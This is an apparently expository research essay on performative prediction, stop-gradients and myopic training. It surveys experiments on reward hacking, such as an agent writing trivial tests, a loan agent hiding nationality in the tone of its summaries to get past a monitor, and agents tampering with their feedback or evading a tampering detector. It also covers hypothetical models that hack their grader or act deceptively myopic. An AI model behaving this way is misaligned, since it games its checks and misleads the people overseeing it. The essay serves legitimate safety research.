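Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem for complete refits depends on a number ρ, which combines how strongly the model affects the data with how strongly the data affect the fitted model. If ρ is below 1, refits converge to a unique stable point. For squared error and a single event, ρ is the largest absolute slope of f. It is 0.6 in the first bank example, 1.5 in the one with three fixed points, and 1.2 here. The last case shows that small steps can converge even when the theorem gives no guarantee and refits do not converge.

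Anagnostides and colleagues found that finding a stable point becomes PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. No efficient algorithm is known for either problem. The problem is this hard even with a quadratic loss and a linear response, but the result concerns models with many parameters. For a single event with a continuous f, repeatedly halving the interval finds a fixed point quickly.

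If f jumps, it may have no fixed point. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the event happens if the forecast is below ½ and otherwise does not. Every forecast is then wrong, and complete refits alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Jumps are realistic, because many institutions act when a prediction crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff below which students receive extra help.

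Their solution is to choose at random among the models that training has produced. If a learner's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data, a uniform mixture of its models approaches stability, regardless of how predictions affect the data. Online gradient descent meets this condition when the loss is convex and its gradients and parameters are bounded. In the threshold example, retraining on all past data brings the forecasts ever closer to ½, and the event happens about half the time.

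A stable mixture is less useful to an overseer than a stable forecast. In this example, each forecast near ½ is for an event that is certain either to happen or not to happen, so the forecasts are right only on average. Treutlein and Hudson apply a stricter test by comparing the learner with an expert who knows f(p) in each round. Under some technical conditions, the learner keeps up with that expert only if its average prediction error goes to zero, which is impossible here.

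Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give an algorithm that finds a mixture to accuracy ε after roughly d·log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. With earlier methods, the number of deployments grew as a power of 1/ε. They also prove that when ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in such a mixture is itself stable, so randomization is unnecessary.

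### Conditional forecasts

Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues consider an epidemic that policy makers will stop by social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases exceeds ½. No single forecast is correct, but the pair "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct however people react, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision about distancing. In general, if a forecast is conditional on everything through which it affects the outcome, the probabilities it describes don't depend on it.

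This restores a correct answer, but a full optimizer may still not give it. Suppose a manager picks whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success, and the actual chances are 50% and 25%. With honest forecasts, the manager picks the first project and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first project, the manager picks the second, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected error falls to 0.1875. Boeken and colleagues prove that under broad conditions, ordinary proper scoring rules cannot guarantee correct conditional forecasts.

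A stop-gradient removes the learner's incentive to steer the manager, but it does not provide outcomes for projects the manager never picks. If the learner happens to start with forecasts of 20% for the first project and 25% for the second, the manager never picks the first, so no outcome corrects that forecast. The learner keeps a false forecast that it had no incentive to create. Occasional random choices by the manager would provide the data to correct it.

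### The correspondence with TD learning

The risk R(θ, w) has the same form as the frozen-target objective H(θ, w) in TD learning. In both, θ determines the target, and w is the prediction fitted to it.

| | TD learning | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| What θ determines | The targets r + γV(s′; θ) | The probability of the event, f(θ) |
| Where the semi-gradient rests | A fixed point, which already fits its own targets | A stable forecast, which is already correct |
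| Where the full gradient leads | A low squared TD error | A low expected loss, as in an optimal forecast |
| What the full gradient reduces besides error | The variance of the targets | The variance of the event |

The last row explains the false reports. In the A-split example, the one-sample residual gradient distorts later estimates to make an earlier target less variable. Similarly, a full optimizer distorts its forecast to make the event less variable. In both cases the loss is an error plus a variance, and the learner adds some error to reduce the variance.

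Double sampling, which removes the variance from the residual gradient, also has a counterpart. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a forecaster by an unbiased estimate of the error alone. Suppose that two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ follow the same forecast p, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Their estimate for squared error is then

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

which has an average of (f(p) − p)². A full optimizer scored this way gains nothing from making the event more predictable, and if a fixed point exists, only fixed points are optimal. It can also find fixed points that repel a stop-gradient learner. With f(p) = 1.5p − 0.25, gradient descent on this error takes a forecast from 0.49 to ½ instead of 0, much as the exact residual gradient can converge where TD diverges. The difficulty is again the second sample, since a bank either fails this afternoon or does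 not.

The comparison with TD learning fails in three respects. First, when the policy is fixed, a TD learner's estimates change its targets but not the rewards it will receive, whereas a forecast helps determine the probability it is supposed to match. Second, a forecast at a fixed point is correct by definition, while a TD learner with limited features may be badly wrong at its fixed point. Third, we can judge the TD fixed point by its accuracy because the true values exist independently of the learner, but judging a forecaster's fixed point requires asking whether the resulting world is a good one.

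TD with a separate estimate for each state has exactly one fixed point when the discount factor is below 1. A forecaster that affects the world may have one fixed point, several or none, because nothing like the discount factor limits how strongly people react to a forecast.

A TD learner computes its own targets, so the training code contains the path from the parameters to the target, and a programmer has to block it explicitly. The path from a forecast to a bank failure runs through depositors, outside the code. The code receives only the recorded outcome, a constant, so ordinary training on the outcomes of deployed forecasts already follows the semi-gradient, even if nobody writes a stop-gradient. However, the influence can still shape training even though its path is missing from the code. A method that tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score well follows the full gradient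 without differentiating f.

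## Looking for ways the blocked influence returns

A stop-gradient removes a forecast's effect on the world only from the derivative of the score. The score still reflects that effect, so the influence can return if anything else in the setup learns from the score. The four places to check are the learning rule, any selection among learners, structures inside the network that both create and exploit an influence, and the objective the trained model has actually learned.

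### Learning from the received score

Treutlein and Hudson note that their forecaster reaches fixed points only because training differentiates the score for an outcome that has already happened. Many learners instead try outputs, record the scores, and repeat the outputs that scored well, without ever differentiating the score.

In the earlier bank example, the bank fails with probability f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p after a forecast of p. A Q-learner could keep an average loss for each forecast it has tried. These averages approach the full objective R(p, p), so the learner ends up announcing 0, the performatively optimal forecast. It does so even though nothing in its code represents the depositors and its horizon is a single forecast.

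A policy gradient has the same effect. Suppose the learner announces m + z, where m is its usual forecast and z is random noise with variance σ². After receiving a loss ℓ, it updates

m ← m − α ℓ z / σ²

Away from the limits at 0 and 1, the average of ℓz/σ² is 0.4 − 0.4m, which is the derivative of the full objective. At the honest forecast of 0.25, this derivative is 0.3, so the learner lowers its forecast. Training with the stop-gradient would leave the forecast at 0.25, because the gradient it uses, 2(p − f(p)), is zero there.

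This works because depositors react to the specific forecast they hear. If they reacted to the forecaster's general tendencies instead, all the forecasts sampled at a given m would meet the same public reaction, and we could not learn about that reaction by comparing their scores. For the same reason, a policy gradient misses the predictor's response in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor reacts to the policy before the agent acts.

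One way to keep the influence blocked is to score an output that the learner did not deploy. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the agent takes one action and asks for feedback on another, drawn independently. In the bank example, the learner would announce m + z₁ and receive a score for m + z₂ against the resulting outcome. If the update uses z₂, its average is 2(m − f(m)), the stop-gradient direction. The paper also proves that if corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whatever action the agent asks about, then in a version of Q-learning the differences between the agent's action values converge to the differences in the uncorrupted feedback.

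A scoring rule can easily grade a forecast that nobody announced, but human approval is harder to separate from an action's influence. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger object that a person must learn about an action to approve it, and that learning about it changes the person's state of mind. Their example is an agent that plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it, while one who doesn't is less able to judge the novel's effects.

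Shortening the reward horizon does not prevent this kind of influence, because it can act within one step. *MONA* removes the incentive to set up a reward hack over several steps, but its agents can still gain by making the human rater believe that an action will turn out well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender with a one-step horizon that always chooses clickbait. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so a longer horizon would discourage it.

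Their other main example has the opposite pattern, in that a short horizon prevents the influence. Turning a user into a conspiracy theorist gives a reward of −100 at first and 100 at each later step, so it becomes worthwhile at the third step. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

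### Selecting whole learners by their scores

Even if the learning rule is safe, the blocked influence can return when an outside process chooses between finished or partly trained learners. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a hyperparameter search that evaluates each learning algorithm by its accumulated loss. In the bank example, a learner that always announces 0 has a lower average loss than one with a stop-gradient. The search therefore keeps the first, although no gradient ever rewarded it for influencing depositors.

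An outer search can even respond to influences that a policy gradient leaves out. In Newcomb's problem, a search that compares whole policies favours taking only the closed box, because that policy receives more reward.

An engineer who deploys ten models and keeps the one with the best live score is also selecting for influence, even without an automated search. Scoring all ten on the same historical outcomes avoids this, since their forecasts can't change past events.

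### The unit tests of 2020

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this route experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in the distribution of its own data. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it were absent, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training. A learner that is too weak may ignore even a revealed incentive, so they built two very small environments in which such an incentive should be easy to exploit.

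The first test is a prediction problem with no inputs and two targets, both with a mean of 0. The best prediction for the current step is therefore 0 for each. But if the prediction for the second target exceeds 0.5, the first target has no variance at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the first target's variance from the next step's error. A learner fails the test to the extent that it increases its current error to reduce the next step's error.

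The second environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. Its rewards are:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the last step | 0 | ½ |
| Defected at the last step | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent's average reward is 0 if it always cooperates and −½ if it always defects. The agent has a discount factor of 0, so the designers want it to defect. It fails if it cooperates more often than it defects.

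The basic learners used stochastic gradient descent in the first environment and REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, in the second. Both almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, PBT replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, including their parameters, and randomly changes the learners' hyperparameters, which here meant only the learning rate.

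With PBT, learners often failed both tests, although the loss, rewards and discount factor had not changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Learners failed only when the population was large enough and the intervals between copying steps were short. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give PBT more chances to copy it.

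PBT revealed the incentive even with T = 1, when it compared agents on only one reward before each copying step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that do no learning of their own. All five cooperate and receive 0, until one switches to defecting and receives ½. PBT then replaces another agent with a copy of the defector. At the next step the copy receives ½, but the original defector receives −½, because it is playing against its own defection from the previous step. PBT then replaces the original with a copy of the new defector.

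Under the same rule, both defectors then receive −½ while the three cooperators still receive 0. PBT starts copying cooperators, and within a few steps all five agents cooperate again. A single reward is enough because an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, and its reward reflects that earlier cooperation.

To separate the effect of this correlation from that of a longer time horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer REINFORCE learner that maximized the sum of the last T rewards. The incentive was revealed only when T was greater than 1, so a longer horizon in the outer loop is enough by itself to reveal it.

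### Cooperation from a Q-learner with γ = 0

They tested correlation separately with a Q-learner that had γ = 0 and no outer loop. It estimated each action's value as the average reward received for that action, and it chose a random action 10% of the time. If its previous action were independent of its current one, defecting would look better by ½. But the learner mostly repeated its previous action, so most of its experience was of cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, and defecting after defecting, which earned −½.

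In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, at about 80–90% of steps in the plotted examples. Its estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. An occasional defection earned ½ and could make defecting look better, but repeated defections earned −½ each and soon made it look worse again. In the other 20 runs, the learner settled on defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

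Krueger and colleagues saw these failures only when they set the initial state to cooperation and gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection. Cooperation then persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, though they did not prove that it would last indefinitely. Without this initialization, the learner always learned to defect.

The result fits with what Bell and colleagues proved about ratifiable policies. At any fixed rate of cooperation, defecting yields ½ more reward, so always defecting is the only ratifiable policy. In the cooperative runs, the estimates stayed nearly tied and the preferred action could keep changing, so these runs had not converged to another policy. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) studies a related case outside the standard theory, in which several stateless Q-learners interact. The usual convergence guarantee does not apply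 there, because each learner's environment depends on the whole history of play through the other learners' changing estimates.

### Context swapping and the recommender test

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in both unit tests to nearly the level without PBT. The main exception was a population of 10 with T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also left no Q-learner cooperating most of the time.

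A larger simulation, in which a small neural network recommended news articles to ten types of user, gave a less encouraging result. Users became more interested in the types of article they were shown, and user types that liked their recommendations used the service more often. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, with and without PBT, using the same random seeds. PBT used 20 learners, copying between them every 10 steps and selecting for accuracy.

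PBT made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. Among learners with the same accuracy, those trained with PBT caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, so greater accuracy alone does not explain the extra change. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change, and it slowed learning when there was no PBT. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge and then require different recommendations.

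The simulation was built so that recommendations changed users, and the pattern held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the mix changed faster than users' interests. The experiments therefore do not measure how often the problem occurs in real products. They show that adding a selection step can reverse a learner's behaviour even when its objective stays the same. Hubinger later published code for replicating parts of the prisoner's dilemma test. Carroll and colleagues extend the question from changes in a learner's data to changes in what people want.

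### One structure that creates and exploits an influence

Influence might also return with no outer search and an ordinary supervised loss, if the same part of a network makes a mistake that makes the next question easier and then benefits from that easier question. Demski considers this arrangement fragile in *Partial Agency*, because other parts of the network can benefit too without being penalized for the mistake. Meanwhile, the gradient from the earlier question strengthens parts that answer it correctly, so the part that makes the mistake can eventually lose its influence over the output.

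Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, proposed a different explanation in the discussion. Learning algorithms usually treat their data points as independent samples from one distribution. Such an algorithm cannot represent the possibility that one answer changes the next question, so its gradients do not reward an answer for doing so. For an agent trained in episodes, the same assumption leaves out effects on later episodes.

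Demski at first accepted this, then called it a red herring because the free-rider argument also applies to predictors that do not assume independence. Demski gave the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable hypothesis and weights each by its simplicity and past accuracy.

A version with two hypotheses shows the mechanism. On every odd-numbered question, the manipulator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the free rider gives it 0.5. The manipulator's mistake makes the next question easy, and both give its correct answer a probability of 0.9. Each pair of questions therefore multiplies the manipulator's weight relative to the free rider's by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Even if the manipulator starts with 99 times the free rider's weight, it has less weight than the free rider after 21 pairs. Eventually it has too little weight to shift the combined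 prediction, and the manipulation stops.

The free rider wins because the method judges each hypothesis on every question, regardless of which one controlled the output. Reinforcement learning instead gives credit to the action the agent took, which lets it reward an early sacrifice. Shah replied that independence was only meant as a particularly clean example. The disagreement still affects what one should check. If independence were the whole explanation, any dependence between training examples would be a warning sign. On Demski's account, one should check whether the benefits of an influence go specifically to whatever created it.

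This also explains why context swapping worked in the unit tests. Under ordinary PBT, each learner has its own environment and benefits from its own cooperation. Swapping gives that benefit to other learners, which can then free-ride. Whether evolutionary algorithms favour manipulators depends on who receives the benefit. A commenter on Demski's essay argued that they would do so by default, but later withdrew the argument.

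Demski also identified a way for manipulation to survive. A trained network might contain an inner optimizer, a structure that searches for ways to achieve some goal. Such a structure could plan the early mistake and use the easy question that follows. Few other parts of the network would have the information needed to exploit its plan, so free riders would not reduce its advantage, and the gradients from both questions would strengthen the same structure.

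The free-rider argument is therefore most reassuring about networks without such a planner. It is also informal and describes where training leads in the long run. Hubinger suggested that far-sighted algorithms may be simpler than ones that ignore some channels of influence, so training might often find the far-sighted ones first. Demski agreed that manipulators might be common in practice for this reason, even if they would lose in the long run.

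### A trained model with a different objective

An inner optimizer's goal can also differ from the training objective. Wei Dai, commenting on Demski's essay, described a model trained by supervised learning whose goal is to minimize the loss value recorded in the computer's memory. Giving good answers is an effective way to achieve this on almost every question. But once the model understands its computer well enough, it might take control of the machine by outputting a string that exploits a flaw in the software processing its answers, then overwrite the loss or the correct answer.

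This model could be entirely short-sighted, because the attack improves the recorded loss on the current question. Demski accepted that myopia does not ensure that a predictor changes only its beliefs to fit the world. A stop-gradient does not help either, because it affects how training changes the parameters, and here the trained model plans the attack itself.

Hubinger replied that such a model would be very surprising, because training should favour goals that are simple, fast to compute and easy to state in terms of the model's inputs. Evolution gave animals an aversion to pain, which they can feel directly, rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which takes a complicated model of the world even to define. A goal about a memory location would also need such a model. Xu and Hubinger later added that a goal of doing well at the training process seems more complicated than most reasonable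 training objectives. They also doubted that training could reach it through steps that each improve performance.

Dai answered that simple substitute goals would eventually do worse than the goal of a low recorded loss if the questions were diverse and training ran long enough. Another commenter described how the goal could drift without any pressure from the loss. A model might start with the goal of giving accurate answers, then learn that a value in memory always agrees with them, and gradually shift its goal to that value.

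The strength of Hubinger's argument depends on what the model has already learned. A goal about the grader is hard to learn if the model must first build a concept of its grader from scratch, but much easier if earlier training has already taught it about computers and grading in detail.

Hubinger was more worried about far-sighted models that appear short-sighted. A model that wants something in the distant future can behave exactly the way training rewards, either because it discounts the future or because it is deceptive. Training preserves such a model because updates depend on its behaviour, not its reasons.

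Researchers now discuss both cases under the name reward-seeking. OpenAI uses the term for a model that represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may value approval for its own sake, much as Dai's model values a low loss. It may also use approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification, as in Hubinger's case. Whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align is one of the open questions in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*. According to the post, the strongest argument that it does concerns models that please their overseers now to accomplish something else later.

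### Signs in logs and tests

The signs differ by route:

| Route | What to look for in the setup | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from received scores | Updates that average or multiply the scores of deployed outputs | Forecasts move away from observed frequencies while scores improve |
| Selecting learners | Tuning, copying or choosing checkpoints by live scores | The behaviour appears with the selection step and disappears without it |
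| One structure that creates and exploits an influence | Outputs that can affect later training examples | Answers stay worse wherever a mistake makes later questions easier |
| A different learned objective | A model that can represent its grader or its training | Often none in ordinary training logs |

In the bank example, score-based learning is easy to recognize from a log of 1,000 forecasts. A learner at the honest fixed point forecasts 0.25 each time and sees about 250 failures. A Q-learner that has found the optimum forecasts 0 each time and sees about 100 failures. The Q-learner has the better average score, so it would look like the more accurate forecaster on a chart of scores alone.

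This comparison can miss the effects of selection if there are several fixed points. An outer search might choose among honest forecasters and keep those whose forecasts lead to the most predictable worlds. Every surviving forecast would then match the observed frequencies. To detect this, one can repeat the training with the same random seeds but without selection, then compare which fixed points the learners reach. If an effect grows when populations are larger or copying is more frequent, as in the unit tests, selection is a likely cause.

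One way to look for a structure that exploits its own influence is to compare answers to similar questions when only some of the answers can affect later training examples. If the two groups of answers differ, a difference that shrinks during training fits Demski's account of free riders, while one that persists is more consistent with a planner. A reply under *Open Problems with Myopia* recommends a similar approach for agents trained in episodes, which is to let actions in one episode affect the next. This can reveal far-sightedness that separate episodes would hide.

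If the attack in Dai's case changed the stored loss or labels, recomputing the loss on another machine from saved outputs and protected copies of the labels would expose the discrepancy. But before the attack, the model's answers may be as good as those of a model whose only goal is accuracy. A far-sighted model that imitates a short-sighted one also produces normal logs for as long as imitation serves its goal, so detecting such a model requires situations in which the two would act differently.

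## Testing trained agents and judging their safety

One way to test an argument about incentives is to give an agent a task that rewards using a certain influence, limit its training, and see whether it uses that influence. MONA shortens the agent's horizon, while decoupled approval blocks an influence that acts within a single step. A 2024 experiment on language models blocked the influence of earlier computation on later predictions inside the network.

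### MONA's one-step training

MONA, the short-horizon method mentioned earlier, comes from Google DeepMind. At each step, its agents learn to choose the action that maximizes

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

The method targets multi-step reward hacks, which are undesired strategies that earn a high return through at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. A one-step learner gets no credit for setting up such a hack unless the setup itself looks useful to the overseer. *MONA* also proves that if the overseer's approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert, so learning from one step at a time need not make an agent weak.

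The paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model scores the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Ordinary training also rewards the test-writing step for the success of the later code. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent given a sorting problem wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and its solution returned the input unchanged. MONA agents had a lower measured reward, but their code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

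In the second environment, the model summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. Nationality always predicts the correct answer in the data, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality.

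Ordinary agents scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. They described the finances of English applicants more negatively than those of otherwise identical Welsh applicants, and the tone then determined the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect their scores.

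The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees this happen. An agent that blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in. Each box earns 1 and each step costs 0.01, so the second box is worth up to 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, read the final rates for neural-network agents from the data released with MONA:

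| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Does the intended task | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

MONA might have avoided the hack only because its agents never discovered it. To test this, the DeepMind researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as training from scratch took.

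### The cost of MONA and its dependence on the overseer

MONA limits an agent to strategies whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. An agent trained this way would probably not learn a move like the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, an example *MONA* gives, which experts first took for a mistake. In January 2025 the paper therefore advised against using the method on the systems of the time and recommended trying monitoring first. It proposed MONA for future systems whose reward hacks people cannot detect. The method also does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

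The horizon can be longer than one step, and in Camera Dropbox the best length depended on the quality of the approval. When the researchers added noise to the approval, one-step agents did the intended task less consistently. A somewhat longer horizon helped, but the hack returned when the horizon was too long.

The approval also must not depend on what the action leads to. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. Training still optimized only one step, but the approval carried information about the outcome, so the agent learned to steer the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected decisions.

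Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. In the safest version in the paper, the overseer judges an action by whether it would help them finish the task themselves. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish the episode in the real environment and bases approval on the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

In March 2026, Heath tested a more realistic overseer by replacing the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. The learned approval was one classifier's predicted probability of intended behaviour minus another's predicted probability of hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack,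 so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. But it does show that MONA's 99.9% depended on very good approval and much longer training.

### Decoupled approval as a stop-gradient

A one-step agent can still gain by corrupting the feedback on its current step. Decoupled approval prevents this. The agent carries out an action a but gets feedback on a second action k, sampled independently of a from the same policy.

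Let δ(k) be the overseer's true approval of k, and c(a) the amount that carrying out a adds to the reading. The policy-gradient update is then proportional to

(δ(k) + c(a)) ∇ log π(k)

where π(k) is the probability of choosing k. Because a and k are independent, the average of c(a) ∇ log π(k) is the product of two separate averages. The average of ∇ log π(k) is zero, since the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. The corruption therefore drops out. In ordinary training k is the same as a, and this term averages to the gradient of the expected corruption, so the agent learns to tamper.

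The frozen-target notation shows why this is a stop-gradient. Let θ be the parameters that choose the action and w those that choose the query. The expected reading is

R(θ, w) = E[δ(k)] + E[c(a)], with k chosen by w and a chosen by θ

Ordinary training differentiates through both, while decoupled approval differentiates only through w. Treutlein and Hudson point out that the same sampling could implement their stop-gradient objective when a score cannot be differentiated directly.

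Suppose an agent has two actions. One does the task and has an approval of 1. The other tampers and has an approval of 0, but adds 5 to any approval reading. If the agent tampers with probability p, its average reading is (1 − p) + 5p = 1 + 4p, so ordinary training raises p. Decoupled approval follows the derivative of the average true approval, 1 − p, so it lowers p.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores their feedback as the distance between two blocks, which an agent can move. All the approval agents had a discount factor of 0, so the experiment separates the effect of a short horizon from that of a blocked influence:

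| Agent | Horizon | Influence on feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Long | Open | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | One step | Open | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | One step | Blocked | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | One step | Open | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | One step | Blocked | 6% | 13.7 |
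| Standard, with reward delivered directly | Long | No path | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a baseline for accidental disturbance. The decoupled policy gradient agent matched that rate. Agents with approval but no decoupling tampered with the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. This is the behavior one would expect from a short horizon with nothing to prevent tampering.

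The fall from 78% to 26% or 18% does not measure the effect of the horizon alone, because the standard agent also learned from rewards instead of approval. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, and a human overseer might be less accurate.

The researchers also tried using a trained detector to penalize tampering. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped detection in 46%. Removing the incentive worked much better here than penalizing detected cases.

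The proof assumes that corruption is the same for every query. An action can break this assumption by raising the feedback only for queries about itself. For example, an argument could persuade the overseer that persuasion is a good strategy.

### Language models with gradients from later tokens blocked

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes internal values called hidden states, which it can use at later positions. Ordinary training therefore adjusts the computation at each position both to predict the next token and to help predict later ones.

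Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much language models prepare for later tokens at the expense of predicting the next one, which they call pre-caching. The alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, is that features useful for the next token are also useful later. They trained models with a stop-gradient on the hidden states of earlier positions, so that later positions still read those states, but errors at later positions no longer shape how the model computes them.

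In the frozen-target notation, their objective is the total prediction loss when θ controls all the earlier positions and w controls the current one. Training follows the derivative with respect to w. If it converges, it reaches a fixed point, where w is the best fit to a past computed with the same parameters. Their convergence theorem requires the current position's parameters to matter more than those of the past. Whether TD learning converges depends on the same kind of comparison, between the optimization force and the target force. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which real language models do not have.

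They first built a task where preparation is essential. In one version, the model must multiply each of the last ten numbers by ten, take the sine of each result, and output the sum. A small model can compute each sine when its number arrives and add them up later, but it struggles to compute all ten at once. Ordinary training reached a loss of 0.0074. Blocked training reached 1.26, which is no better than always answering zero.

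On natural text the difference was much smaller. These are the losses of models with the architecture of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, after training from scratch:

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Gradients from later tokens blocked | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 is about 6% of the benefit the model gets from earlier positions. In another test, a model that read the ordinary model's hidden states but trained only on the next token reached a loss of 3.26. Preparing for later tokens therefore raised the ordinary model's next-token loss by only about 0.02. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do.

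The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, which was tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from models that had already been trained normally, so part of the gap may come from incomplete adaptation to the block. Even the largest model is small by current standards, so the results do not show how much today's leading models prepare.

Later evidence suggests that the task matters too. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output token contains about the tokens that follow. The information was mainly about the next few tokens when the text came from an artificial grammar, but the amount remained comparatively high for later tokens in path-finding problems. This measurement cannot distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because the same features could help predict both the next token and later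 ones.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a block of this kind may make a model easier to interpret, because everything the model computes at a position would go toward predicting the next token. The block does not limit the effects the resulting text can have in the world.

### Objections to myopia as a safety property

Demski's objection, described earlier, is that an agent with a one-second horizon could still seize the world's resources within that second. *MONA* partly answers this by proposing to make each step smaller than the smallest one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. The paper admits that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems and that its size is uncertain. The rule is easy to follow for an agent that moves a box one square at a time, but much harder for one that can start a long-running program with a single command.

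In the discussion under Hubinger's 2019 post, Demski also worried more broadly that changing an agent's goals to remove its reasons for causing trouble is like building a barrier against something smarter than the builder. The builder has to guess how it will approach the barrier. Demski preferred to work on making systems do what people want.

Turner replied that some changes remove an agent's reason to tamper instead of adding an obstacle to tampering. For example, an agent that judges future outcomes by its present goals has no reason to tamper with its later reward signal, however intelligent it is. Demski agreed that a very good understanding could provide a solution. Decoupled approval is closer to Turner's example than to an obstacle, but only as long as its assumption about corruption holds.

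Turner's own objection was that myopia is poorly matched to the motive behind deception. Deceptive models gain from defecting later because power is useful for almost any goal, and Turner thought a penalty on gaining power would target this motive more precisely. Hubinger replied with the amplification example described earlier, in which myopia improves capability, but accepted that myopia would be a disadvantage in value learning, where a system learns what people want, and that Turner's proposal might be better there.

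David Krueger asked whether anyone could tune such a penalty. According to Turner, a designer needs only a lower bound on how much more impact a catastrophe has than a reasonable plan, and some idea of how much reasonable plans can achieve. Turner was less sure that an agent with the penalty would pass it on to agents it builds.

Hubinger's reply addresses the drawbacks of myopia but does not refute Turner's main point. A short horizon removes an agent's motive to gain power for use after the horizon, but not for use within it. If an agent can do a lot in one step, limiting its power would address the danger more directly.

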